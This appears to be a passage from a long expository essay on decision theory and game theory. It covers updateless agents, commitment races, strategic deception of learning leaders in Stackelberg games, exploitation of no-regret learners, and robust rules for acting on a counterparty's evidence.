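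Meeting Omega doesn't settle whether an updateless agent should pay, because the agent's policy also determines what it would have received from Nomega. Several participants in these forum discussions thought that this objection proved too much, since one can reverse the verdict on any thought experiment by inventing a being that rewards the opposite choice. Others appealed to the prior, including one reader who argued in a reply to *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* that an agent with a broad prior pays because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. A Nomega is a more complicated hypothesis because it has to care how the agent would treat someone else.

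Complexity is an unreliable guide to how common a counterparty is when counterparties have motives. Frauds are also more complicated than honest muggers, but they are common because fraud is profitable. A better reason to expect few Nomegas is that Nomega gets nothing in return for its $10,000. Imperfect human versions may still exist. For example, an insurer that offered better terms to companies known never to pay ransoms would reward refusal in much the same way.

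A predictor can also exploit the agent more subtly, by setting the odds in its own favor. Omega can replace the coin with a mathematical question that the agent cannot answer in time, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd. If Omega picks the digit blindly, the question works like a coin. But a comment on *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes an Omega that searches for complicated false statements and promises a reward only if the statement is true, so it always collects and never pays. This Omega counts as a fraud in the agent's accounts, and the limit of 49.5 frauds per fair mugger applies to it too. Unlike an ordinary fraud, it has said nothing untrue, so the agent can't expose it by checking its honesty and has to know how it chose the question.

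Another reply in that discussion adds that fair selection can make paying reasonable even when the agent can see that the statement is false. If the same process was equally likely to produce a true statement, the policy of paying gains on average despite its losses on false ones.

### The race to commit first

Fraudsters adapt to a policy that is already in place. When both sides can commit, each has a reason to commit first. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes agents that care only about consequences as both bullies and cowards. They threaten whenever they expect the victim to give in, and they give in to credible threats regardless of how the threats came about, so whoever commits first can control the other.

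The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose a driver gets 0 for driving on while the other swerves, −1 for swerving while the other drives on, and −10 for a crash. A driver known to wait and see will get −1, because the other will drive on. A driver who throws out the steering wheel gets 0 unless the other has done the same. If the chance that the other has done so is c, the expected payoff from committing is −10c, which is better than −1 as long as c is below 10%.

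Suppose both drivers put that chance at 5%. Both expect to lose only 0.5 by committing, so both throw out their wheels and get −10. Each driver's prior was wrong about how someone reasoning the same way would act. The guarantee of at least 0 would not have applied even with a correct prior, because nobody can decline to play Chicken.

In Kokotajlo's account, a driver moves first by committing before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of who acts earlier in time. Even thinking hard about the other driver can count as learning. Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, so such agents are under pressure to do it early, when they know least.

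Commitments meant to prevent bullying can cause the same disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies but define bullying by different standards of fair division. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, of which B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two shares and gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, or about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands total about 117 units, and each regards the other as a bully.

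Kokotajlo argues that even capable agents may fail to foresee this problem and commit wisely, because the incentive to be early pushes them to commit before they have become wise, at least about this. Costly fights over commitments are fairly rare among people, but people find it hard to bind themselves, whereas an AI system might only have to change its code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad to have had no way to enforce the resolution.

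Opinions differ on how serious the problem is, and Kokotajlo was not certain it is a big one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) initially proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has committed. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument within days, and now defends the proposal only as a way to stop a small overlap between commitments from escalating. In the division above, the overlap is the 17 units that both sides claim.

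### Does learning expose an agent?

In 2024 Martín Soto argued that the race reflects a trade-off that no decision theory can remove. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can choose better when that information matters, but anyone who can influence or predict the information gains some control over the action. For example, a driver who swerves whenever the other drives on will never crash, but the other driver can always make him swerve by driving on. Soto added that learning everything first and then deciding what to use does not avoid the trade-off, because that decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned.

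Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Functional Decision Theory*, objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. He argued that learning, for such an agent, just means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. It never needs to stay ignorant, because it can always respond as if it had not heard the news. In his view, learning could harm it only if someone punished it specifically for having learned, and that person should have to give up something of their own to do so.

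*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) has an example that helps to place the disagreement. Omega runs the mugging with smaller stakes, paying $2 when a hidden bit is 1 and asking for $1 when it is 0. The agent may first look at a clue, itself equally likely to be 1 or 0, that matches the hidden bit 75% of the time. Without looking, paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. If the agent looks and pays only when the clue is 1, it gets

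0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

so the clue is worth having. This assumes that when Omega works out what the agent would have done with the other hidden bit, it keeps the clue as it was. Suppose Omega instead imagines the clue changing to 0 along with the hidden bit. It then concludes that the agent would have refused, and never pays. The agent still hands over $1 whenever the clue is 1 and the hidden bit is 0, so it averages −$0.125.

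This example does not refute Yudkowsky's claim. An updateless agent that knows how Omega makes its predictions can look at the clue, ignore it, and collect its $0.50. Soto accepted the point about fear but argued that a problem remains, because the agent has to decide in advance, using only its prior, which information its actions may depend on. If it is wrong about how Omega treats the clue, it will use information it should have ignored or ignore information it should have used. Agents with different priors will also make different choices about what to use, and may then fail to coordinate.

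Yudkowsky's and Soto's positions are compatible. Yudkowsky is right that more information cannot lower the expected value of an agent's best policy, when that value is calculated from the agent's own prior. But that calculation is accurate only if the prior is correct about other agents, and Soto doubts that any agent knows enough about its rivals to stop revising its prior.

A participant in the same discussion suggested a middle course for Chicken: against a driver who has committed to driving on, the agent should drive on just often enough that the bully does worse than by cooperating. Two cooperative drivers who tossed a coin over who swerves would average −0.5 each. If the agent drives on 6% of the time, the bully averages −0.6, and the agent's own average against a bully falls from −1 to −1.54. That loss is worthwhile if the policy deters enough future bullies, but it achieves nothing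 against those who never considered the consequences, so the choice again depends on the agent's prior.

### Open-minded updatelessness

*Embedded Agency* notes that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. Open-minded updatelessness is meant to work without that assumption. When the agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of the possibility, and switches to the best policy under that prior. One of the idea's originators, in a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, says the agent may also revise its prior after reflecting on how priors ought to be set.

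In another version of Chicken with the same payoffs, the other driver goes first, after perfectly predicting what Alice will do. If her policy is to drive on regardless, an ordinary driver swerves, and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve on seeing the other drive on, an ordinary driver drives on, and she gets −1. She therefore commits to driving on.

Alice has not considered that some drivers never swerve. If their share is p, her policy is worth −10p, while swerving is worth −1 against any driver, so she should swerve if p is above 10%. Suppose she now sees the other car drive on, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that such drivers exist. If she is closed-minded, she ignores the thought and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what share she should have expected at the start, and swerves if her answer is, for example, 20%.

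This is still different from updating. Only a driver who never swerves would have driven on against Alice's original policy, so a crash is certain if she drives on too. If her answer had been 5%, the open-minded Alice would still drive on, because by her revised prior she loses 0.5 on average by accepting a crash in one case out of twenty, and 1 by giving way to everyone.

An ordinary driver can exploit Alice's willingness to revise her policy. If he foresees that she will think of reckless drivers and swerve, he drives on too, and she gets −1 instead of 0. But if 20% of drivers really are reckless, she is still better off for having revised, because swerving gives her −1 on average and keeping to the original policy would have given her −2. Some versions of the theory forbid any revision that a counterparty could exploit in this way, which leaves her with the −2. The theory's originators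 prefer the version that lets her swerve, on the ground that she would have chosen to swerve if she had known about reckless drivers from the beginning.

That defence depends on Alice's revised prior being accurate. If she settles on 20% when the true share is 1%, she loses 1 on average by revising, whereas she would have lost only 0.1 under her original policy. She would do even worse if she spread her belief evenly over all the hypotheses she could name, since she would give reckless drivers a probability of one half as soon as she thought of them. A counterparty could then trigger a revision at will by mentioning a suitable possibility.

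Kokotajlo raised a similar objection, that agents would race to behave strangely to influence one another's revised priors, although these may be harder to shift than beliefs formed by ordinary updating. The originators replied that this only gives others an incentive to tell the agent things it would have wanted to know from the start. But a counterparty also chooses what to mention. It will bring up the drivers who never swerve and leave out those who only pretend they won't. Anyone with a clever argument can put the same pressure on an agent that revises its priors by reflecting on how to set them.

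Fraudsters could use this against an open-minded agent that had never heard of counterfactual mugging. Once they describe the game, the agent must estimate what share of such requests is genuine. If the promised reward on heads is R dollars, paying $100 is worthwhile when that share is above 100/R. The threshold is 1% for a promised $10,000 and 0.01% for $1,000,000. Since a fraudster can promise more at no cost, the agent's estimate of the genuine share must fall at least proportionally as the promised reward rises. Otherwise, a large enough promise will get the agent to pay. An owner who doesn't trust the agent's estimates can instead cap its total payments to such requests at, for example, $500, which limits its losses to that amount however many fraudsters there are and whatever they promise.

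## Can a committed agent safely learn about its counterparty?

A cap on payments limits the damage from a wrong prior but doesn't correct the prior. An agent could instead study its counterparty and commit only once it knows what the counterparty wants. But the counterparty supplies the evidence, so if it knows that the agent is learning, it can behave in whatever way leads to the commitment it would like.

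### Pretending to want something else

Take Conitzer's game with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs, which come first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

As before, a leader who knows the follower's payoffs commits to an even mix, and the follower plays Right. The leader now averages 3.5 and the follower 0.5.

Now suppose the leader has to work out the follower's payoffs from its replies to a series of trial commitments. The follower plays Left every time, as if Left were always better for it. Top earns the leader 2 against such a player and Bottom earns it 1, so the leader commits to Top. The follower then gets 1 instead of 0.5, and the leader gets 2, the same as if it couldn't commit at all.

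Another lie serves the follower just as well and hurts the leader less. If the follower plays Right only when the leader is practically certain to play Bottom, the leader's best commitment is Bottom, which gives the leader about 3 and the follower about 1. But the follower has no selfish reason to prefer this lie to the first.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows that a follower can in this way induce any combination of a commitment and a reply that gives the leader at least its maximin value, and no others. The maximin value is the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. In the game above it is 2, from playing Top.

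In the proof, the follower picks the commitment it wants the leader to make and answers every other one with the reply that hurts the leader most. Any other commitment then gives the leader at most its maximin value, so the leader accepts the one the follower picked. The follower can't push the leader below that value, because the leader can always play its maximin strategy.

Birmpas and colleagues show that a leader can't protect itself by checking whether the follower's replies fit a consistent set of preferences. The follower can get any outcome that inconsistent replies would produce by acting on some set of false payoffs instead, which makes it look sincere. It can also compute the best false payoffs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game.

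The follower can gain a lot by overstating the value of its alternative, much as a job candidate might invent a rival offer. In one of their examples, the follower can take a safe option worth 0.1 or cooperate with the leader. If it cooperates, the leader gets 1 when it plays its first action, and the follower gets 1 when the leader plays its second. The leader plays its first action 90% of the time, which leaves the follower just enough to keep cooperating. The leader averages 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower acts as though its safe option were worth 0.99, the leader can play its first action only 1% of the time if it wants the follower to cooperate, so the leader averages 0.01 and the follower 0.99.

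By the strict definition, this is forgone surplus and not exploitation. If the leader can refuse to deal, its maximin value is at least its outside option, and the lie can't reduce the leader's payoff below that.

This protection lasts only as long as the follower keeps up the act. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a lie helps both sides. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. A leader who knows that the follower prefers to defect will defect too, so both get −2. If the follower acts as if it prefers to return cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating and both get −1. But if the follower then defects, it gets 0 and the leader gets −3, which is worse than the −2 the leader could have guaranteed itself by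 defecting.

Many dealings take several moves, and *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) extends the theory to games in which the players take turns. If the leader can commit only to definite moves, the maximin condition still describes exactly what the follower can induce. If the leader can randomise, the conditions are stricter, because the follower's pretended preferences have to make sense at every later stage. Even so, the follower can find its best lie in polynomial time, and it does at least as well as it would against a leader who couldn't randomise.

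### Making honesty pay

A leader who expects lies can design its commitments around them. In the main example of Gan and colleagues, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas and a poacher raids one. Black-market prices vary, so the poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the poacher knows which.

| Area patrolled, area raided | Ranger | Poacher of type A | Poacher of type B |
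|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1, 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2, 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the ranger's best plan is to patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then expects 0 from either area and raids area 1, and the ranger averages 0.5. Against type B, the best plan is an even split, which gives the ranger 0. But if the ranger tries to learn the type from the poacher's behaviour, a type A poacher will act like type B. The poacher then faces the even split, raids area 1 and averages 1 instead of 0, and the ranger gets 0 against both types.

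The ranger can fix this by keeping both plans but shifting the even split slightly towards area 1, so that a type B poacher prefers to raid area 2. This lowers the ranger's average against type B from 0 to −0.005. A type A poacher posing as type B must now also raid area 2, where it loses on average, so it does better to be honest. The ranger averages 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.2475 over both types. A single plan for all poachers would give it at most 0.

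Finding the best menu of plans is much harder in larger games. Gan and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can come reasonably close to the best menu in every game. The problem becomes manageable if the leader can choose each type's plan by lottery and requires the menu to make honesty the best choice for every type.

### Who learns faster?

A follower needs to know something about the leader's payoffs to choose a good lie. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that the follower can learn what it needs by experiment, even when the leader keeps its payoffs secret. The follower reports one set of false preferences after another, perhaps through new accounts on a shopping site, and sees how the leader commits in each case.

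In the game above, a follower that pretends it always plays Left sees the leader commit to Top, and learns that Top is the leader's best action against Left. By adjusting its false preferences until the leader is indifferent between two outcomes, the follower can learn how the leader trades them off. It only needs to know in which direction the leader's payoff rises for each reply and which outcomes clear the maximin value, not the leader's exact payoffs.

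The number of experiments grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but a leader who wants to learn how even an honest follower responds to every commitment can need exponentially many. For example, 40² is 1,600, while 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. Chen and colleagues take the exponential result from a 2019 paper by Peng and others.

This comparison concerns the worst case for the leader, and many games are easier. The follower's result also assumes that the leader treats each new account as a new customer and commits optimally against whatever that customer reports. When several outcomes are equally good for the leader, the follower must also be able to ask about a particular one. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the follower needs this ability. A leader can make the experiments harder by charging for new accounts or by offering everyone the same terms.

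Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* that earlier work on follower deception is too pessimistic because it lets the follower report a false profile. Their leader is a regulator that offers people personal subsidies for greener choices, such as taking public transport, and infers each person's profile from past choices. Someone willing to take the train can pose as a devoted driver only by driving. Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what such a person can gain. The limit becomes tighter as profiles become harder for the regulator to tell apart, so a less accurate regulator may suffer less manipulation. Their simulations with data on London travellers showed the same deterrent effect.

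In the game above, a follower posing as a Left player similarly loses by lying during trials, because it gets 0 instead of 1 whenever the leader tries Bottom. Once the leader commits, the lie earns the follower an extra 0.5 per round. After ten such trials, the follower comes out ahead only if the leader will keep its commitment for more than 20 rounds. More trials and shorter commitments therefore discourage deception, but each trial of Bottom against a liar earns the leader 1, when Top would have earned it 2.

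### Learning on the job

Instead of studying its counterparty first, an agent can commit to an algorithm that learns as the dealings go on. The usual standard for such algorithms is regret. If a_t is the counterparty's action in round t, b_t is the agent's action and u is the agent's payoff, then

regret = max over b of Σ u(a_t, b) − Σ u(a_t, b_t)

Regret is the amount by which repeating the best single action in every round would have outperformed what the agent did. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero no matter how the counterparty plays.

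A no-regret agent that can refuse to deal averages at least its outside option in the long run, since otherwise it would regret not having refused every time. No-regret learning is therefore a safe commitment against any counterparty, provided the dealings last long enough. But the agent can still forgo a great deal of surplus, because regret is measured with the counterparty's moves held fixed, which leaves out the better offers the counterparty might have made to a different agent.

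*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can collect it. The seller offers one item per round to a buyer who values it at 0.25 in half of the rounds, 0.5 in a quarter and 1 in a quarter, for an average of 0.5. With a fixed price, the seller can earn at most 0.25 per round.

The buyer keeps a separate record for each value and nearly always picks the option with the best total so far. Braverman and colleagues call such algorithms mean-based. Many common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including Multiplicative Weights, which raises the weights of options that do well. The seller lets the buyer stay out or take the item at a price that the buyer learns only afterwards. The price is 0 for the first half of the rounds and 1 for the second.

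At a value of 1, the buyer never loses by buying, so it always buys. At 0.5, it gains 0.5 per purchase in the first half and loses 0.5 per purchase in the second, so its total gain from buying stays positive until the end. At 0.25, its early gains run out after two thirds of the rounds. The seller sells at a price of 1 in every round from the halfway point to the two-thirds point, and in half of the rounds after that. It averages 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 per round instead of 1/4.

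The seller can get arbitrarily close to 0.5, the buyer's entire value, by adding more options, each with its own switch from free to expensive. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to auctions with several mean-based buyers. The buyers still do no worse than if they had stayed out.

It may seem obvious that the buyer should stop when the price jumps. Braverman and colleagues reply that it is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan, because the buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly. They do find two changes that help:

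| Buyer's rule | Most the seller can average per round |
|---|---|
| Mean-based, and willing to bid above its value | just under 0.5 |
| Mean-based, but never bids above its value | about 0.292 |
| Also compares its record with what it would have done at lower values | 0.25 |

A buyer that never bids above its value can't fall for the free items, because it has to bid 1 to get them. The seller can still take advantage of the buyer's tendency to repeat bids that have done well, by lowering its minimum price over time. The buyer pays what it bids. For the first third of the rounds only a bid of 0.5 wins, and after that a bid of 0.25 wins too. When its value is 1, the buyer keeps bidding 0.5 to the end because that bid has done so well.

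The last rule in the table removes the seller's advantage altogether. In the original example, the buyer stopped buying after two thirds of the rounds when its value was 0.25, but continued when its value was 0.5. If it had behaved at 0.5 as it did at 0.25, it would have avoided the later losses. Against a buyer that checks for this kind of regret, the seller can do no better in the long run than charge the best fixed price.

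### Swap regret

The same weakness appears in games that have nothing to do with auctions. In this one, the counterparty picks the row and its payoff comes first:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can get by committing to one lottery over its actions when the other player gives its best reply. Here the counterparty's Stackelberg value is at most 0. The counterparty would like the agent to play C, but C is a best reply only if the counterparty plays Up at least half the time, and the counterparty then averages at most 0.

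Suppose instead that the counterparty plays Up for the first half of the rounds and Down for the second half. A mean-based agent starts with A, which earns 0.1 per round. After the switch, A loses 1 per round, which wipes out its lead within another 5% of the rounds. The agent then moves to C, because B has not yet recovered its losses from the first half. It plays C for the last 45% of the rounds, and the counterparty earns 2 in each. The counterparty therefore averages 0.9 per round over the whole game, but would have earned only 0 by committing.

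The agent has no regret about this. Its total is 0, and neither A, B nor C, played throughout, would have earned more. But in every round in which it played C, it could have earned 1 by playing B. Swap regret counts such mistakes:

swap regret = max over π of Σ [u(a_t, π(b_t)) − u(a_t, b_t)]

Here π is any rule that replaces each action with another, such as "play B wherever I played C". The agent's swap regret is 0.45 per round.

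Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a counterparty can get at least about its Stackelberg value in the long run against any no-regret agent. It only has to repeat its best commitment, adjusted slightly so that the agent strictly prefers the desired reply, until the agent learns to give that reply. This assumes that, for any two of the agent's actions, each is sometimes better than the other. An agent that commits to learning therefore gives its counterparty the leader's role. In some games, the counterparty can do even better against mean-based agents, as in the example.

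If the agent has no swap regret, the counterparty can't beat its Stackelberg value. Averaged over all the rounds in which the agent played C, the counterparty's moves form a lottery over Up and Down. If another action were a clearly better reply to that lottery than C, the agent would have swap regret, so C must be close to a best reply. The counterparty therefore earned no more in those rounds than it could have by committing to the lottery, which would earn it at most its Stackelberg value. The same holds for the rounds in which the agent played A or B.

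With only two actions, any no-regret algorithm also has no swap regret. Swap regret also considers exchanging the two actions, but the gain from that is the sum of the gains from always playing one and always playing the other. The counterparty's trick therefore works only against an agent with at least three actions.

*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) shows that a counterparty's best long-run response to a no-swap-regret agent is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round. The agent then faces a fixed commitment, so the counterparty does not lure it and then switch strategies. The agent may still get a poor share, like the honest follower in the first game, who got 0.5 when 1 was possible.

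One or both sides may also not want to learn this way. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), a player who stops using a no-swap-regret algorithm against an opponent who continues can guarantee its own Stackelberg value. At least one player therefore has a reason to stop unless both already get close to their Stackelberg values, which is impossible in many games.

### Optimism, slow learning and hidden types

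Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) algorithms, another popular family, add a bonus to each action's average reward and pick the action with the highest total. The bonus is larger for actions tried less often, which makes the algorithm explore. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the leader first rewards one of the UCB follower's actions to raise its average, then switches to a strategy against which that action is no longer the follower's best. The leader does this through legitimate moves in the game, without tampering with the rewards. In a class of games with suitable payoffs, the leader earns strictly more in total than its Stackelberg value would allow, but the paper doesn't claim that this works in every game.

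*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) confirms that a counterparty can't manipulate a no-swap-regret agent for a lasting gain in a finite game with no hidden information. But the counterparty's average payoff may fall to its Stackelberg value very slowly, so an agent that deals with each counterparty only a few hundred times may get little protection.

An agent with hidden information needs a stronger condition than low swap regret. Suppose it has a private type that changes from round to round, like the buyer's value. In each round it then chooses a plan, with one lottery over actions for each type it might have. Checking ordinary swap regret separately for each type misses improvements the agent could make by using one type's behaviour for another, and Braverman's buyer needed those improvements.

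*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) therefore introduces linear swap regret. It represents each plan as a list of probabilities and measures how much better the agent would have done by applying one fixed linear transformation to all its plans. Without hidden types, this is the same as swap regret. If an algorithm doesn't keep linear swap regret low, there is a game in which a counterparty can beat its own Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round, for as long as they play. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* also cites a 2025 paper by Arunachaleswaran and others for the finding that having no swap regret is too weak a guarantee in games with hidden types or several moves per round.

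### Holding an informed opponent to a limit

So far, the agent has been learning what its counterparty wants, or how to respond to it. In other cases, the counterparty knows which game the two are playing and the agent does not. Aumann and Maschler solved the zero-sum version of this problem in the 1960s.

Suppose a thief knows which of two warehouses, north or south, will hold all the valuable stock this year. The guard considers both equally likely and can watch only one per night. The guard sees which warehouse the thief enters, but won't know what is missing until the end of the year. The thief scores 1 by entering the right warehouse while the guard is watching the other.

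If there were only one night, the thief would go to the right warehouse and succeed half the time. Over a year, though, his first visit would reveal the location, and the guard would watch that warehouse from then on. The thief does better to ignore what he knows and choose at random every night. He then picks the right warehouse half the time and finds it unwatched half the time, so he succeeds on a quarter of nights on average.

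Aumann and Maschler proved that this is the best he can do in the long run. Let p be the guard's prior for north, and let u(p) be the value of a single night to a thief who knows no more than the guard. Then the long-run value per night to the informed thief is

v(p) = cav u(p)

where cav u is the concave envelope of u, the construction that gave the seller's best signal. Here u(p) = p(1 − p), which is already concave, so the envelope adds nothing and v(1/2) = 1/4. The thief's knowledge is worth nothing in the long run, because he can't use it without revealing it. In games where u is not concave, the informed player gains by revealing part of what it knows.

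The guard can enforce this limit without working out the thief's plan. He keeps two running averages of the thief's score, one calculated as if the stock were in the north and the other as if it were in the south. If only the northern average is above 1/4, he watches the north, and likewise for the south. If both are above 1/4, he chooses at random, with probabilities proportional to how far each average exceeds 1/4. If neither is, he can watch either place. A theorem by David Blackwell implies that, under this rule, both averages end up at no more than 1/4, whatever the thief does.

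This commitment is unusually safe because the limit holds wherever the stock is, even if the guard's prior is wrong. In general, the uninformed player can hold an informed opponent to cav u(p) in the long run, but the strategy and the limit in each state may depend on the prior.

### When the gap never closes

Few dealings are zero-sum, and in other games the agent may hope to do more than limit its losses. Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) ask in *Is Knowledge Power?* whether an uninformed player can catch up by playing for long enough. In their model, both players are fully rational, and each chooses an algorithm for the whole series of rounds. In equilibrium, neither can gain by switching algorithms. The paper compares each player's payoff with its average Stackelberg value, which is what it could get by leading if it knew the game.

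Their central example, slightly simplified, has two equally likely games. The informed player chooses A or B and its payoff comes first, while the agent chooses C or D:

| | Game 1, C | Game 1, D | Game 2, C | Game 2, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| B | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

If the agent knew that it was in game 2, it would commit to D. The informed player's best reply would be B, and the agent would get 2. In game 1, the informed player always prefers A, so the agent would lose 32 by playing D. It should play C instead and get 1. Its average Stackelberg value is therefore 1.5.

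To reach that average, the agent must play D in game 2 and avoid it in game 1, so it must learn which game it is in. Its own payoffs are the same in both, so it can learn this only from the informed player's behaviour. If the informed player behaves in game 2 as it would in game 1, the agent plays C and the informed player gets 1, but if it reveals that they are in game 2, it gets only 0.1. The informed player therefore does better by continuing to play A, and the agent gets 1 in both games.

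Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives the agent its 1.5, however long the two play. They also show that a fairly good private signal about the game doesn't solve the problem. For any accuracy short of certainty, there are two games, with suitably large stakes, in which the agent falls short in every equilibrium. By contrast, every set of games has an equilibrium in which the fully informed player gets its Stackelberg value by playing its best commitment each round while the other player uses a no-swap-regret algorithm.

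The agent may fall short even when it learns which game it is playing. In some equilibria, the informed player's behaviour eventually reveals the game, but only because the agent's algorithm doesn't use this information to claim a better share. If it did, the informed player would have switched to an algorithm that revealed less.

Evidence from outside the relationship has no such drawback. If the agent receives independent signals that become accurate enough to identify the game, there is an equilibrium in which it gets its full Stackelberg value. In the example, the agent would play D once it was sure of game 2, and B would be a best reply for the informed player. An agent with a fixed budget for learning may therefore do better spending it on an outside source than on more rounds with the same counterparty.

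If neither player is fully informed at the start, the better-informed player no longer has a reliable advantage. In another example from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, one player has an action that pays between 1 and 2 in the first game and between 3 and 7 in the second, so it learns which game it is in by playing that action once. The other player cannot learn this from its own payoffs, which are identical in both games. Even if it began with the more accurate signal, it is the less informed player from the second round on. However accurate the two signals are, if both are imperfect, there is a set of games for each player in which no equilibrium gives that player its average Stackelberg value.

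## Which rules for acting on a counterparty's evidence are safe?

An agent with no outside source of evidence has to act on what its counterparty supplies, but it can choose in advance a rule for how it will respond. This makes the agent the Stackelberg leader, and the counterparty chooses what evidence to produce after learning the rule.

### Demanding stronger evidence

In the purchasing example, the seller's best signal leaves the agent with nothing because the agent buys as soon as its posterior reaches 0.5. Suppose the agent commits to buying only at a posterior of at least t. A seller that can produce any evidence will pass every good lot and just enough bad ones to bring the posterior after a pass down to t. It then sells a share 0.3/t of all lots, and the agent earns

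0.3 − (0.3/t − 0.3) = 0.3(2 − 1/t)

This is 0 at t = 0.5, about 0.27 at t = 0.9 and 0.3 at t = 1. The agent has to be truly committed, because a lot with a posterior of 0.7 is worth 0.4 to it, which would tempt it to buy. If the seller expected it to give in, the posterior after a pass would soon return to 0.5.

An agent with a strict threshold misses profitable trades when the seller cannot meet it. If the best available inspector is right nine times in ten, a clean report raises the posterior to only 0.79. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 never buys, and forgoes the 0.2 per lot that it could have earned from those reports. A threshold of 0.79 would let the agent buy on this inspector's clean reports and would stop the seller from relabeling failed lots as clean. If the threshold were 0.5, the seller could relabel a third of the failed lots and bring the agent's average earnings to 0.

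The best threshold is therefore the strength of the strongest evidence the seller can produce, which the agent may not know. With a compromise threshold of 2/3, the agent loses 0.15 against a seller that can prove anything, and at most 0.15 against one whose evidence never reaches 2/3.

With any threshold of 0.5 or more, the agent averages at least 0 if its posteriors are correct. A high threshold also gives some protection against a wrong prior. When the agent believed three lots in ten were good but only one was, it lost 0.29 per lot by buying at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.9 it would have gained about 0.06. But a high threshold doesn't help much against hidden tests. A test that just meets the 0.9 threshold passes about 5% of bad lots. If the seller can run it twenty times and show only a pass, 62% of bad lots get through, and an agent that treats each pass as the result of a single test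 loses about 0.14 per lot. Only a threshold of 1, which means buying only on conclusive proof, is safe against both a wrong prior and any number of hidden tests.

### Fixing how often to buy

In *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026) ask what a receiver should commit to when it knows neither the sender's aims nor what evidence the sender could supply. They assume the sender cares about the receiver's payoff but also has a bias towards some actions, which can be any size but doesn't depend on the facts. They also assume the receiver sees which test the sender chose and can interpret the result correctly.

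If the agent knew the seller's aims and available tests, it could commit to following the reports if the seller used the best inspector and threaten to buy nothing otherwise. Bergemann and colleagues call this rule "shoot-the-agent". In the purchasing example, the agent earns 0.3 under this rule from a seller with access to an honest inspector. But a seller that has only the nine-in-ten inspector cannot comply, so the agent gets 0 from it instead of 0.2. The threat also doesn't work on an adviser that would rather the agent didn't buy.

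Their answer is a quota rule, under which the agent commits to buying a fixed share of lots and uses the evidence only to choose which ones. The seller then sells the same amount whichever test it chooses, so it has nothing to gain by slanting the test. Because it also cares about the agent's payoff, it picks the available test that is most useful to the agent.

With a 30% quota and full information, the agent buys exactly the good lots and earns 0.3. With no information, it must still buy 30% of lots, so it buys at random and averages 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12. The quota therefore leaves the agent worse off than its outside option in exactly the case where the myopic rule of buying at 0.5 would have kept it safe.

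Whether a quota is a good rule therefore depends on the standard. The max-min criterion ranks rules by their lowest possible average result. Min-max regret ranks them by the largest gap between what the agent gets and what it could have got by knowing the seller's aims and evidence. The competitive ratio uses the smallest fraction of that benchmark instead of the gap. Bergemann and colleagues prove that some quota is optimal under each criterion, but the best quota differs:

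| Rule | Result if no evidence exists | Result if the seller can reveal everything but mainly wants sales | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at a posterior of 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 30% quota | −0.12 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 22.5% quota | −0.09 | 0.225 | 0.09 |

The last row shows approximately the quota that minimises the largest regret. The best quota under max-min is never to buy, which guarantees 0. Every threshold of 0.5 or more also guarantees 0, and a threshold sometimes earns more. An owner who mainly wants to avoid exploitation therefore has no reason to choose a quota over a threshold, though one who mainly fears missing good deals might.

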